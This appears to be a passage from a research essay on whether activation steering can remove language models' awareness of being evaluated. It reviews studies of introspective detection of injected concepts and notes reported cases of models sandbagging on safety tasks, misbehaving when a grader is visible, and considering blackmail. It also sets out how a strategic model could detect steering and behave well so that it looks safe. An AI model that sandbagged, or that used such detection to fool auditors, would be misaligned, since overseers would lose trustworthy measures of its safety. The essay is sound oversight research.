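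Those figures alone don't show that the guesses caused the behaviour, since the scenarios that were easiest to understand may also have been the easiest to pass. Hsu and Arnesen therefore ran an experiment varying what they told the models. Stating only that the agent was under evaluation made no significant difference, but stating the right or wrong purpose moved success substantially in opposite directions. The first result doesn't establish that removing the belief would have no effect, because the models already said they were under evaluation in most test cases, so the statement told them little. Infobae reports that the researchers also cautioned that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately, and that six models are a small sample.

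Steering with a "test or real" vector would leave most of this effect in place. The evaluation prompts used to build such a vector usually have many different purposes, so averaging over them cancels much of what is specific to each one. Steering adds the same vector to every run, so at the layer where the tester adds it, a run with the right guess and a run with the opposite guess differ exactly as much as before. Removing a direction instead would erase only the part of that difference along that direction.

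If steering removes a model's belief that it is being tested, later layers might also drop some guesses about the test's purpose, because those guesses depend on there being a test. But the model could still believe that a piece of text is a prompt injection, since that belief is about the text and a model can hold it during ordinary work too.

Guesses with opposite effects can also cancel out in the audit's result. Suppose a model always suspects a test and is equally likely to guess its purpose correctly or to guess the opposite. It ignores warnings in 40% of runs after a correct guess and 80% after an opposite one, and would ignore them in 60% if it suspected nothing. Steering that completely removed the suspicion would leave the overall rate at 60%, so the auditor would find no effect, even though each guess had shifted the rate by 20 percentage points. Sorting the unsteered runs by the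 purpose the model inferred would reveal the cancellation, at least where the model states its guess.

In some models, the belief that a grader is present brings out the bad behaviour. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst flawed training tasks they could find. The model cheated readily on benchmarks but was no worse than the ordinary model on alignment tests unrelated to hacking or grading. When the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible, it did things it had otherwise refused to do, such as helping with a terrorist plot. Steering that removed its belief in a grader would probably make this model look safer, which would be misleading if it were later deployed with visible automated checks, as programming agents often are.

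In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, describes the more familiar pattern. Covert misbehaviour increased after the evaluation-aware parts of a model's reasoning were removed. An auditor therefore can't know in advance whether suspicion will make a model behave better or worse.

A model's beliefs about what a task is for can affect its performance even when its beliefs about being tested are held constant. In an OpenAI experiment that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, GPT-6 Astra completed about 16% of the hidden scoring items when the prompts presented coding tasks as capabilities research, and about 10% on otherwise matched tasks presented as safety research. Marcus Williams, whose comments appear in the same post, says there is no evidence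 that the underperformance was strategic. He suggests that the model may find the tasks dubious but not want to refuse openly. A steering vector for whether a task is a test or real doesn't target that judgement.

The error that Hsu and Arnesen found could reverse as models become more capable. Their models seem to have scored lower partly because they misunderstood the test. A model that always understood the test might do better on it than in real use, and the test would then overstate the model's safety. This is an inference, though OpenAI has found that reasoning about grading and oversight grew during capabilities training. For now, the scores are still somewhat useful for comparing models, because models that did better on the test also tended to do better in real use.

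### Turning activations into text

Anthropic has developed a tool that can bring up beliefs the auditor had not thought to look for. A natural language autoencoder translates an activation into a written description and then tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one for Claude Opus 4.6 from two copies of the model. One copy, the verbaliser, receives a single activation in place of an ordinary token and writes a few short passages about it. The other, the reconstructor, reads those passages and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activation h. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average of

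‖h − ĥ‖².

The error can be small only if the description carries information about h, but this objective doesn't require the description to be readable or true. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and later penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from its starting behaviour. The autoencoders accounted for 30–40% of the variation in the activations after the initial training, and 60–80% once finished.

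They applied the tool to the blackmail test, in which the model learns that an engineer called Kyle is going to retire it and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail. Its reasoning never mentioned a test, but the descriptions of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

The researchers checked how common this was in seven alignment evaluations and nine capability evaluations. They sampled 50 tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and flagged the transcript if the description of even one token referred to a test. This rule flagged two of 50 transcripts of real programming work, both conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of the 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its text. The model mentioned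 a test in more than 5% of transcripts only in the blackmail evaluation.

The comparison shows that verbalised awareness is a poor guide to what the activations contain, but not all ten results would necessarily matter to a safety auditor. In some capability evaluations, the descriptions included the benchmark's name or a remark that a question looked like an exam, and a model can recognise the format of a chemistry exam without behaving any differently.

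Strangely, in the blackmail evaluation, the model mentioned testing in more transcripts than the autoencoder flagged. The responses were thousands of tokens long, so a sample of 50 tokens could easily miss the sentence about testing. But even the descriptions of tokens next to such a sentence didn't mention testing. Anthropic's activation oracle, with a similar 50-token rule, had flagged a very high share of blackmail transcripts from the same model. The measured absolute level of hidden awareness evidently depends on the tool and on how the researchers grade its output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using their measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

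### Checking the belief during a steered run

With such a tool, an auditor can read the model's activations during the steered run to check whether the belief is still there, instead of assuming that steering worked. This is the best reply to the problems above, and some evidence supports it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered Opus 4.6 towards and away from evaluation awareness in six evaluations, at the strength Anthropic had used in its own audit. In all six, hidden awareness rose when they steered towards it and fell when they steered away. They also re-examined transcripts from the original audit. In six of the audit's nine alignment evaluations, the autoencoder detected almost no awareness even without steering. In the other three, hidden awareness and remarks about testing both fell steadily as the steering grew stronger. Opus 4.6 was a frontier model in early 2026, and these results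 suggest that steering does more than stop it from saying that it is being tested.

Because the descriptions are open text, they can also show a model's beliefs about what a test rewards. In one small experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while the system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the reward appeared in the descriptions. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and converted the edit into a steering vector, which made odd answers much more common. An auditor might use the same method to steer a model's beliefs about a test's purpose. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

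A fall in measured awareness under steering may partly be an artefact. The researchers added the steering vector at every layer up to and including the one the verbaliser reads, as well as later layers, so the activation it received already contained the push away from awareness. The verbaliser could have reported less awareness even if the rest of the model's processing had not changed. In the blackmail evaluation, the drop in remarks shows that steering did affect later processing. The two general-knowledge and science benchmarks had no remarks before steering, so they can't show the same effect.

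An auditor could reduce this problem by subtracting the known steering vectors from an activation before reading it. The result would more closely reflect the model's own processing, including any suspicion it had formed again. Auditors could also check by changing the prompts, which adds no vector. When the researchers had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, measured awareness stayed the same or fell in each, though several differences were small enough to be noise.

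The descriptions also contain many false statements. The researchers checked them against the text the model had read and found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims were more reliable when they recurred across several tokens. They could not check claims about the model's beliefs this way, because nobody can observe those beliefs directly. The verbaliser might also infer from other information in the activation that the model is being tested, even when the model had not drawn that conclusion.

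A reading that finds no suspicion is harder to interpret than one that finds some. If suspicion appears at 50 tokens of a 5,000-token response, a random sample of 50 tokens misses all of them about 60% of the time. Reading the whole response takes a lot of computation, since each activation needs a description of about 500 tokens, and the researchers consider it impractical beyond roughly ten thousand tokens. An auditor could instead concentrate on the points where the model reads a clue or makes a decision.

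The choice of layer also affects which beliefs an autoencoder can reveal. In a separate experiment, the researchers studied a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers. An autoencoder just before the model's midpoint showed that the model represented these flaws as a general phenomenon. Autoencoders two-thirds of the way through revealed individual flaws but not the general idea. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 was also two-thirds of the way through, so it could miss a belief that is easier to read at another layer.

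Asking the model afterwards whether it was being tested takes less effort, but its answer may not reflect what it thought while working, and a strategic model could lie. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that an autoencoder may be more honest than the model it reads, because its training rewards it for describing the activation fully.

There is no clear sign yet that larger models are harder to read. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 reconstructed activations less accurately than the autoencoders for two smaller Claude models, but its descriptions scored highest on four of five tests of informativeness. The three also differed in training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale. Longer agent tasks will make the sampling problem worse unless reading activations takes less compute. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic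 says its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. A low reading of suspicion under steering is therefore most informative when the same tool has detected suspicion in unsteered runs of the same kind of test.

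## Whether models notice steering without being trained to

Even when steering removes a model's suspicion that it is being tested, the model might notice the steering, and a strategic model could treat that as evidence of a test. Most of the evidence on whether models notice comes from experiments in which researchers add a vector for an ordinary word, such as "bread", and ask the model whether it notices anything.

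### The concept-injection experiment

Jack Lindsey ran this experiment on nine Claude models, the newest of which was Opus 4.1, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). His employer, Anthropic, announced the results in October 2025 in *Signs of introspection in large language models*. To build the vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it replied to the prompt "Tell me about bread", then subtracted its average activations on the same prompt with other words in place of "bread".

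The model then read a message from a researcher who said they could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half of the trials. The next message asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. On injection trials, Lindsey added the vector to the residual stream from just before this question until the end of the reply. On control trials, he added nothing.

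Three rates describe the results of such experiments:

- The detection rate is the share of injection trials in which the model reports an injected thought.
- The false-positive rate is the share of control trials in which it reports one.
- The identification rate is the share of injection trials in which it reports an injected thought and also names the right concept.

A detection rate means little without the false-positive rate, because a model that answered "yes" at random would have the same rate for both.

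Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before writing the concept word, so that it could not have inferred the injection from its own text. None of the production models reported an injected thought in 100 control trials, which is still compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to 3%.

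At low injection strengths, the model usually noticed nothing. In one trial with the vector for "ocean", it denied detecting a thought and then remarked that the ocean was calm. At high strengths, it became absorbed in the concept or stopped making sense. When Lindsey injected the vector at a late layer, the model sometimes noticed only after the word had appeared in its reply.

The kind of vector also mattered. Opus 4.1 did best with vectors for abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", and rarely noticed random vectors. Even when Lindsey made random vectors as long as a concept vector at strength 8, four times his usual strength, Opus 4.1 reported a thought in only 9 of 100 trials.

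### Replications in open models

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Both models often detected an injection but named the wrong concept. "Apple" made up 75% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The wrong guesses were unrelated in meaning to the injected concept, so the models seem to have detected that something was unusual without identifying it.

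Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found the same ability in Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B. They varied the prompt to test whether the model was claiming detection only as a way to mention the concept. Detection persisted, still without false positives, when the prompt invited the model to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. Lindsey had found the same with Opus 4.1.

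Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, made the task harder by turning off the steering before asking the question. They steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first part of a conversation, whose wording they had fixed in advance. A transformer stores intermediate results for the text it has already read and uses them to process later tokens. When the researchers then asked about an injection, the model could rely only on traces in these stored results.

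By default the model almost always denied an injection, and its probability of answering "yes" rose only from 0.2% without an injection to 0.3% with one. The researchers also used the logit lens, which converts the activations at a middle layer into the word the model would produce if it stopped there. The probability of "yes" began to rise around layer 48 of 64, came close to 100% around layers 58 to 62, and then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. The earlier layers therefore carried information about the injection that the final layers mostly suppressed.

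Much of the signal appeared in the answer when the prompt included a document that explained how a transformer could access its earlier states and contained the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With this document, the probability of "yes" was 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% without one. Filler text of the same length had only a minor effect.

The table gives the main results. The studies used different prompts, steering strengths and rules for judging answers, so the rates do not rank the models.

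| Model | Study | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Lindsey | About 20%, counting only trials with the right concept named | 0 of 100 trials |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Lederman and Mahowald | 4.3–31.7%, depending on the layer | 0 of 50 trials |
| Qwen3-235B | Lederman and Mahowald | 3.6–53.9%, depending on the layer | 0 of 30 trials |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | 0.3%; 39.9% with the document | 0.2%; 0.8% with the document |
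| Gemma3-27B | Macar and colleagues | About 39% at strength 4 | 0% |

Lederman and Mahowald's counts of zero false positives come from small samples. The true rate could be almost 10% where they ran 30 trials and about 6% where they ran 50. Their detection rates also exclude incoherent replies, which were common at high steering strengths and in some layers.

### How the disturbance reaches the answer

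Macar and colleagues traced how Gemma3-27B detects concepts injected at layer 37 of 62. They used transcoders, networks that rewrite the output of a model's feed-forward blocks as a sum of many separate features. They found two kinds of feature that matter for detection, which they call evidence carriers and gates.

Evidence carriers are most common in the layers just after the injection. Each responds to a particular direction and becomes more active as steering in that direction gets stronger. Some are tied to a subject, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to "granite", while others respond to interjections and abrupt changes of topic. There are hundreds of thousands of them, and detection doesn't depend on any small group.

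Gates sit in later layers and promote the answer "No". They are most active when nobody has injected anything. When an injection disturbs the activations, the evidence carriers suppress the gates, so the model no longer defaults to "No" and can report the injection.

The researchers tested this account by changing the features directly. When they reset the leading gates in steered runs to their unsteered values, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied gate values from steered runs into unsteered ones, the model reported an injected thought in up to 25.1% of cases, although none had been injected. The gates therefore cause much of the model's answer, but other parts of the model must contribute, because the copied values did not reproduce the full detection rate. Resetting the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate.

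The carriers cover so many directions that an auditor could not count on finding one that this circuit fails to detect. But the circuit misses some concepts. Gemma reported an injection in 97% of trials with the vector for "trees" and in none with the vector for "monuments".

### Where the ability comes from

Pretrained base models do not have this ability. The base version of Gemma3-27B reported an injected thought in about 40% of injection trials and 42.3% of control trials. After post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, its detection rate at strength 4 was still about 40%, but its false positives had disappeared. Post-training may therefore have mainly taught the model to say "No" unless something disturbed it. This fits the finding that the main gate was much weaker in the base model. Lindsey also found that base Claude models had high false-positive rates and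 could not tell injection trials from controls.

To find out which part of post-training is responsible, Macar and colleagues tested OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers published versions from each stage. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good answers, did not produce detection. After this stage, the false-positive rate was 11.5 percentage points higher than the detection rate. The next stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. After DPO, the false-positive rate had fallen to about zero, and the detection rate was 9.8 points above it.

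Detection seems to depend on training that compares good and bad answers. When the researchers ran DPO themselves on the fine-tuned version, the gap rose to 14.4 points. It was only 0.6 when they shuffled which answer in each pair counted as preferred, and −13.5 when they instead continued supervised training on the preferred answers alone. The subject of the training data mattered little, since each kind of data produced some detection on its own. Developers could therefore give a model the ability to detect steering by accident, through ordinary preference training.

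Post-training also discourages models from reporting what they detect. Macar and colleagues suspected that models learn to deny having thoughts or internal states, so they removed the refusal direction from Gemma3-27B. At strength 2, the detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, the identification rate from 4.6% to 24.1%, and the false-positive rate from 0% to 7.3%. Results were similar in four other models with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

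A rough calculation suggests that the edited model was mostly more likely to answer "yes" with or without an injection, rather than better at detecting one. In the edited model, an injection multiplied the odds of a "yes" by about 22, from 0.079 to 1.76. If it had the same effect in the original model, the 10.8% detection rate would imply a false-positive rate of about 0.5%, close to the zero that the researchers measured. The calculation ignores the large differences between concepts. If it is roughly right, the original model already had most of the information but refused to report it.

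### Whether a "yes" means that the model detected anything

*Introspection or entropy?*, a LessWrong essay, offers a simpler explanation. Steering may make a model less certain of any answer. Since the normal answer to the detection question is a confident "No", less certainty means more "Yes" answers. Once the model has said it detects a thought, it has to name one, and the steering, which is still active, makes the injected word the most likely choice. The essay calls this second step concept leakage.

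The essay reports tests on 14 open models. Its author injected concepts while asking the models either whether they detected a thought or whether the Earth was flat. On average, the injection pushed both answers towards "yes" by about the same amount, though individual models differed widely in both directions. When the normal answer to a question was a confident "Yes", injection tended to shift it towards "No". When the author asked about one concept, such as "oceans", while injecting a very different one, such as "masquerades", the models said yes about as often as when the two matched.

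The absence of false positives doesn't resolve this objection, because researchers measure false positives in trials without an injection. A rate of zero shows only that the question alone doesn't prompt a "yes". An injection could still cause the model to say "yes" without the model detecting anything.

Lindsey's control addresses the objection more directly. He injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was "No", and Opus 4.1 did not say yes more often. The essay's author replies that counting answers can hide a shift. If steering multiplies the odds of "yes" by 55, a probability of 12% rises to 88%, but a probability of 0.005% rises only to about 0.25%, too small a change to notice. Comparing the underlying odds would be fairer than comparing answers.

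Lederman and Mahowald made such a comparison in the middle layers of their two models, and the results support detection. Steering raised the odds of "yes" on the detection question far above the control level, even in trials where the model finally answered "No". On unrelated questions, it mostly left the odds of "yes" unchanged or lowered them.

Their other controls, however, show that steering produces false claims when the prompt suggests them, and part of the measured detection rate must come from this. They reused the original prompt's wording to tell Qwen3-235B that Donald Trump might be injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. At one layer and strength, the steered model agreed in 16.3% of coherent trials that he was, and in a similar test it claimed to feel hands 29% of the time. Both rates were below the rate for the real question. But at many other layers, it claimed that another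 model had received an injected thought about as often as it claimed this of itself.

Macar and colleagues considered a narrower version of the objection, that some concept vectors happen to point along a single direction that makes the model say yes. If so, steering along a direction and steering against it could not both produce detection. But for 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts, the model detected the difference between the two vectors both when it was added and when it was subtracted. They also took the direction that best separated detected concepts from undetected ones and swapped the vectors' components along it between the two groups. Detection of the easily detected concepts fell from 66.1% to 39.0%, but swapping everything except that component lowered it almost as much, to 44.4%.

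These tests rule out a single "yes" direction as the explanation, but not a general loss of certainty, which steering in either direction could cause. However, a loss of certainty would at most make "yes" as likely as "no", so it could not produce one of the strongest results, detection in 97% of trials with "trees". Macar and colleagues also cite an experiment by Godet in which a model detected injections above chance in a task with no yes-or-no answer.

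The evidence for concept leakage is stronger. In their post *Mechanisms of introspective awareness*, Macar and Yang call it unsurprising that models name the concept more often as steering gets stronger. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped steering at the end of the prompt, Qwen's detection rate barely changed, but it mentioned the right concept much less often at later layers. Leakage therefore explains many of the cases where a model names the right concept, but not how the model detects the steering beforehand.

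It also doesn't explain the results of Pearson-Vogel and colleagues. In a reply under the essay, a member of their team pointed out that the team had switched the steering off before the model answered. The model could still pick out several of the nine injected concepts from a numbered list. In the best case, its choices carried 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about the concept. However, it never identified "cats" or "bread". Traces of a concept could also guide the model's choice without the model recognising them as an injection.

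Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested whether models can tell an injection from an unusual prompt. They added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, without changing its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often reported injections in these trials too. When the researchers offered "textual manipulation" as a third answer, both models still failed to tell the two apart. Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports may reflect a general sensitivity to anything unusual.

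The evidence suggests only that steering leaves traces that affect later layers and make some models more likely to report something unusual. These models often can't identify the disturbance or tell whether it came from their activations or from the prompt. This limited ability may not qualify as introspection, but it could still undermine an audit. Singh and colleagues note that a simple rule could report an intervention whenever the activations grew too large, without any self-monitoring. A strategic model could use such a rule to detect steering as effectively as it could use self-monitoring.

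### What carries over to a steered audit

The standard prompt tells the model that an injection may happen, but an auditor would not. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had noticed the concept. Macar and colleagues also found fewer detections and more false positives when their prompt didn't mention injection. In an audit, nobody asks the model whether it notices anything unusual, and it is working on another task.

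A low rate of reports is only partly reassuring, because the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B contained a strong signal that did not show in its answers. It is unknown whether such a signal affects behaviour when nobody asks about it. The effect of the added document is also a worry, because recent training data may already include Lindsey's abstract and descriptions of steered audits. A model trained on that data may not need a prompt saying that steering is possible, though information from training may not have the same effect as a document placed directly before the question.

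The vectors also differ, since none of these studies injected an evaluation-awareness vector. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues mention steering against evaluation awareness as a reason for their work, but their nine concepts were ordinary ones such as "love", "music" and "bread". Most of the other vectors represent harmless nouns. Opus 4.1 noticed a "shutdown" vector in one of Lindsey's hand-picked examples, but a few such examples cannot show how often models notice vectors of that kind.

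A vector that makes a test feel like deployment might be harder to notice than one for "bread", because the idea of talking to a real user fits most conversations, while a thought about bread is out of place in one about neural networks. Another of Lindsey's experiments supports this. He put the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply where it made no sense, and the model afterwards called it an accident. When he also injected the "bread" vector before that point, the model accepted the word as intended. A model can therefore mistake steering that fits the text for its own thought. But a strong sense of deployment might be out of place in a badly contrived test scenario.

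If the audit's vector weakens refusal, it could also weaken the model's habit of denying internal states, which might make a model that noticed the steering more likely to mention it. That would help the auditor, because a report in the transcript is easier to find than a hidden signal. The refusal experiment also gives weak evidence about whether models notice edits that remove a direction. With its refusal direction removed and no concept injected, Gemma reported an injected thought in only 7.3% of trials. But the question was about added thoughts, so it may not be a good test of whether the model noticed that something was missing.

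The more often a model notices the particular vector in use, the more detection would distort an audit. Suppose a strategic model misbehaves in 10% of runs when it suspects nothing and behaves well whenever it notices steering. If steering removes all suspicion of a test and the model notices the steering in a share d of runs, the audit will measure a misbehaviour rate of 10% × (1 − d). With d at 20%, the measured rate is 8%, which is a small error. With d at 97%, as for "trees", it is only 0.3%, so the model looks safe.

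An average over many concepts is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will notice the steering in a particular audit. An audit uses the same few vectors in every run, so the model might notice the steering almost every time or almost never. The model also wouldn't need to be certain it was being steered before acting on the suspicion. If it mistook an odd prompt for steering in a few percent of ordinary conversations, it would behave well in those too and lose little by doing so.

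The random-vector control does not solve this problem. Opus 4.1 rarely noticed random vectors, and when Pearson-Vogel and colleagues replaced a concept vector with random noise of the same length, the probability that the model answered "yes" barely changed. A model might therefore notice the audit's vector and behave well, but miss the random ones. Vectors built from pairs of harmless sentences, like Anthropic's controls for Opus 4.6, are probably a fairer comparison.

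An auditor could test for detection directly by running the concept-injection experiment with the audit's own vector, layers and strength. Ideally, the auditor would ask the model both with and without a warning about injections, and check the middle layers for signs of detection as well as the answer. A negative result would not prove that the model fails to notice steering during a real task, but a positive one would be a good reason to distrust a low misbehaviour rate.

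### Whether more capable models notice more

Lindsey's results are the main reason to expect detection to improve. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, the most capable models he tested, did best, but among the other seven, performance did not track capability closely. His experiments also predate the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they include none of the models in Anthropic's steered audits.

In some comparisons between open models, the larger model was also better at detecting steering. Macar and colleagues found a higher detection rate in Qwen3-235B than in Gemma3-27B, and a rigid answer format suppressed detection in Gemma but not in Qwen. Qwen2.5-72B averaged 88.6% accuracy across injection and control trials when given the document that had helped Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which averaged 69.6%.

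Other results do not fit this pattern. Singh and colleagues found clear detection in Qwen-3-32B but almost none in Qwen2.5-72B. The document about introspection lowered accuracy in Llama-3.3-70B from 75.2% to 37.9%. In *Introspection or entropy?*, a Qwen model with only 1.7 billion parameters showed the largest shift in its answers to the detection question relative to its answers to factual questions. *Same size, different mind*, a post on a personal blog, reports detection in a 32-billion-parameter model tuned for code but not in one of the same size tuned for chat.

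Results can conflict even for the same model. Lederman and Mahowald found that Llama 3.1 405B detected steering, but a forum post, *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, contradicts this. Steering strength might explain the conflict, since Lederman and Mahowald found much less detection in Llama at strengths of 3 to 6 than at 7 to 10. *Same size, different mind* also found no effect in any model until the strength was corrected.

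It is therefore plausible that models notice steering more often as they become more capable, but the evidence is mixed. Researchers have compared models that differ in both size and post-training, using different prompts and steering strengths, and the OLMo results show that post-training alone can create the ability without any change in size. A better test would take several sizes from one model family, give them the same preference training and find the best steering strength for each. Until someone runs that test, auditors have no sound basis for predicting a frontier model's detection rate from a smaller model's.

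## Whether detection can be trained, and how it depends on steering strength

Models without special training detect some injected vectors and miss others. Fonseca Rivera and Africa asked how well a model could detect them if trained to do so. They also worked out how detection should depend on steering strength, which an auditor can choose. Weaker steering is harder to detect but does less to remove a model's suspicion.

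### How strength affects detection

The argument starts from H, the residual stream at the layer and token where the tester will add the vector. H is a list of several thousand numbers that is fixed for a given prompt x but differs a little between similar prompts. Fonseca Rivera and Africa treat these differences as Gaussian, meaning they follow a bell curve in every direction. The distribution has an average μ(x) and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. Steering replaces H with H' = H + αv, which moves the average by αv and leaves the covariance unchanged.

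A detector that knew μ(x), Σ and v could do no better than to calculate

s = vᵀΣ⁻¹(H' − μ(x))

and report steering whenever s passed a threshold. Engineers call s a matched-filter statistic. The bracket subtracts the activation that the prompt would normally produce, which leaves ordinary variation plus any steering. Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance matrix, gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot anyway. Multiplying by vᵀ, which is v written as a row, measures how much of the remainder lies along the steering vector.

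In unsteered runs s averages zero, and steering raises the average to αvᵀΣ⁻¹v. The standard deviation of s is √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v) in both cases. Dividing the shift by the standard deviation gives the signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v).

If v changed only one number, by 2 units, and that number had a standard deviation of 1, the SNR at α = 1 would be 2. With a standard deviation of 4, the SNR would be 0.5, and the same change would be much harder to notice.

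When √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v) = 1, the SNR is α. A 1% false-positive rate requires a detection threshold 2.33 standard deviations above zero. With that threshold, the detector catches steering in about 9% of runs at α = 1, 37% at α = 2 and 95% at α = 4. Steering that usually escapes detection is therefore only a few times weaker than steering that is almost always detected.

The trained version of Gemma 2 9B showed a similar jump, with detection rising from zero at α = 0.5 to 56% of injections at α = 1 and 94% at α = 2. Fonseca Rivera and Africa take this to confirm their analysis, but the fit is loose. With √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v) chosen to match the 56% and false positives again at 1%, the formula predicts about 14% at α = 0.5 and over 99% at α = 2. Almost any detector would also improve with strength, so the results support the general picture more than the exact formula.

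The formula implies that the more clearly a model represents the difference between tests and real use, the easier it is to detect steering that erases that difference. An audit's vector is the average activation on deployment prompts minus the average on test prompts, so α = 1 moves a typical test prompt to the deployment average. Under the same Gaussian assumptions, √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v) is the distance in standard deviations between the two kinds of prompt, which also determines how accurately a linear probe can separate them. If the best probe is right 90% of the time, the distance is about 2.6, and the ideal detector would catch steering at α = 1 in 59% of runs. If the probe is right 99% of the time, the detector would catch it in 99% of runs.

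This calculation describes an ideal detector, and no one has shown that a frontier model contains anything close to one. The detector also needs an estimate of what the prompt would have produced without steering, and steering at many layers and tokens may distort that estimate. Still, the calculation gives a reason to expect steering to become easier to notice as evaluation awareness grows, even if models don't get better at examining their own activations.

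### Training models to report steering

Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained seven open models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small set of trainable weights and leaves the original weights fixed. They built vectors for 500 concepts by subtracting the average activation on 152 everyday words, such as "table" and "lamp", from the activation on the concept. In most detection examples, they injected one of these vectors and trained the model to report it. In the rest, they injected random noise or nothing and trained the model to say it detected no injection. Half of the 13,656 training examples were ordinary instructions, included to preserve general ability. Training took about four hours per model on one graphics processor.

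They then asked the models whether they detected any injected thoughts, using 121 concepts that had not appeared in training. These ranged from "violin" and "betrayal" to Python code and words in 13 languages.

| Model | Detection before training | Detection after training | Right concept named after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% |
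| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

No trained model reported an injection in its 125 clean trials, but the true false-positive rate could still be about 2%, and Gemma's was 4–6% in a separate test that varied which token received the vector. The larger model did better within both the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, but a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters nearly matched a Llama model ten times its size. The figures for the weaker models are unstable. Llama 3 8B detected 43% of injections in the main test and 88% in a comparison of layers that included the depth used in the main test.

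Detection training greatly reduced some models' general ability. Gemma's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 73.9% to 51.1%, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. The Qwen models lost less. Shrinking the adapter's effect restored some of Gemma's ability. With the effect at 70% of full size, Gemma still detected 77% of injections and scored 67.0% on MMLU and 66.5% on GSM8K.

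A loss as large as Gemma's is not inevitable. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) trained three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on a different task, in which the model saw ten sentences and had to say which one had a vector injected into it. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. They avoided yes-or-no questions because steering Llama-3.1-8B made it more likely to answer "yes" by the same amount whether they asked about an injected thought or about whether humans can breathe underwater.

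Training raised the smallest model's average accuracy from 9.6% to 60.6%, the 3B model's from 14.4% to 34.7% and the 8B model's from 16.8% to 28.3%. These averages cover many layers and strengths, and at the best settings each trained model reached 100%. MMLU scores fell by only about 2 points in the smallest and largest models. However, the models only had to choose a number from one to ten. The claimed transfer to a second task, saying which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, is also unconvincing on average. The smallest model improved from 30.2% to 52.2%, but guessing would give 50%.

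Training a model on steering at many layers can teach it to recognise steering at many layers, so auditors may not escape detection by choosing an unusual one. In tests by Hahami and colleagues, the smallest model averaged 28.2% across all tested layers when they always injected at the same layer during training, and 60.6% when they varied the layer.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports success with a much smaller change, a single trained bias vector that the model adds to its activations whether or not anyone is steering it. Training this vector raised detection of concepts outside the training set by 75 percentage points without increasing false positives. The vector is the same in every run, so it carries no information about whether a particular run is steered. That information had to come from processing the model already did.

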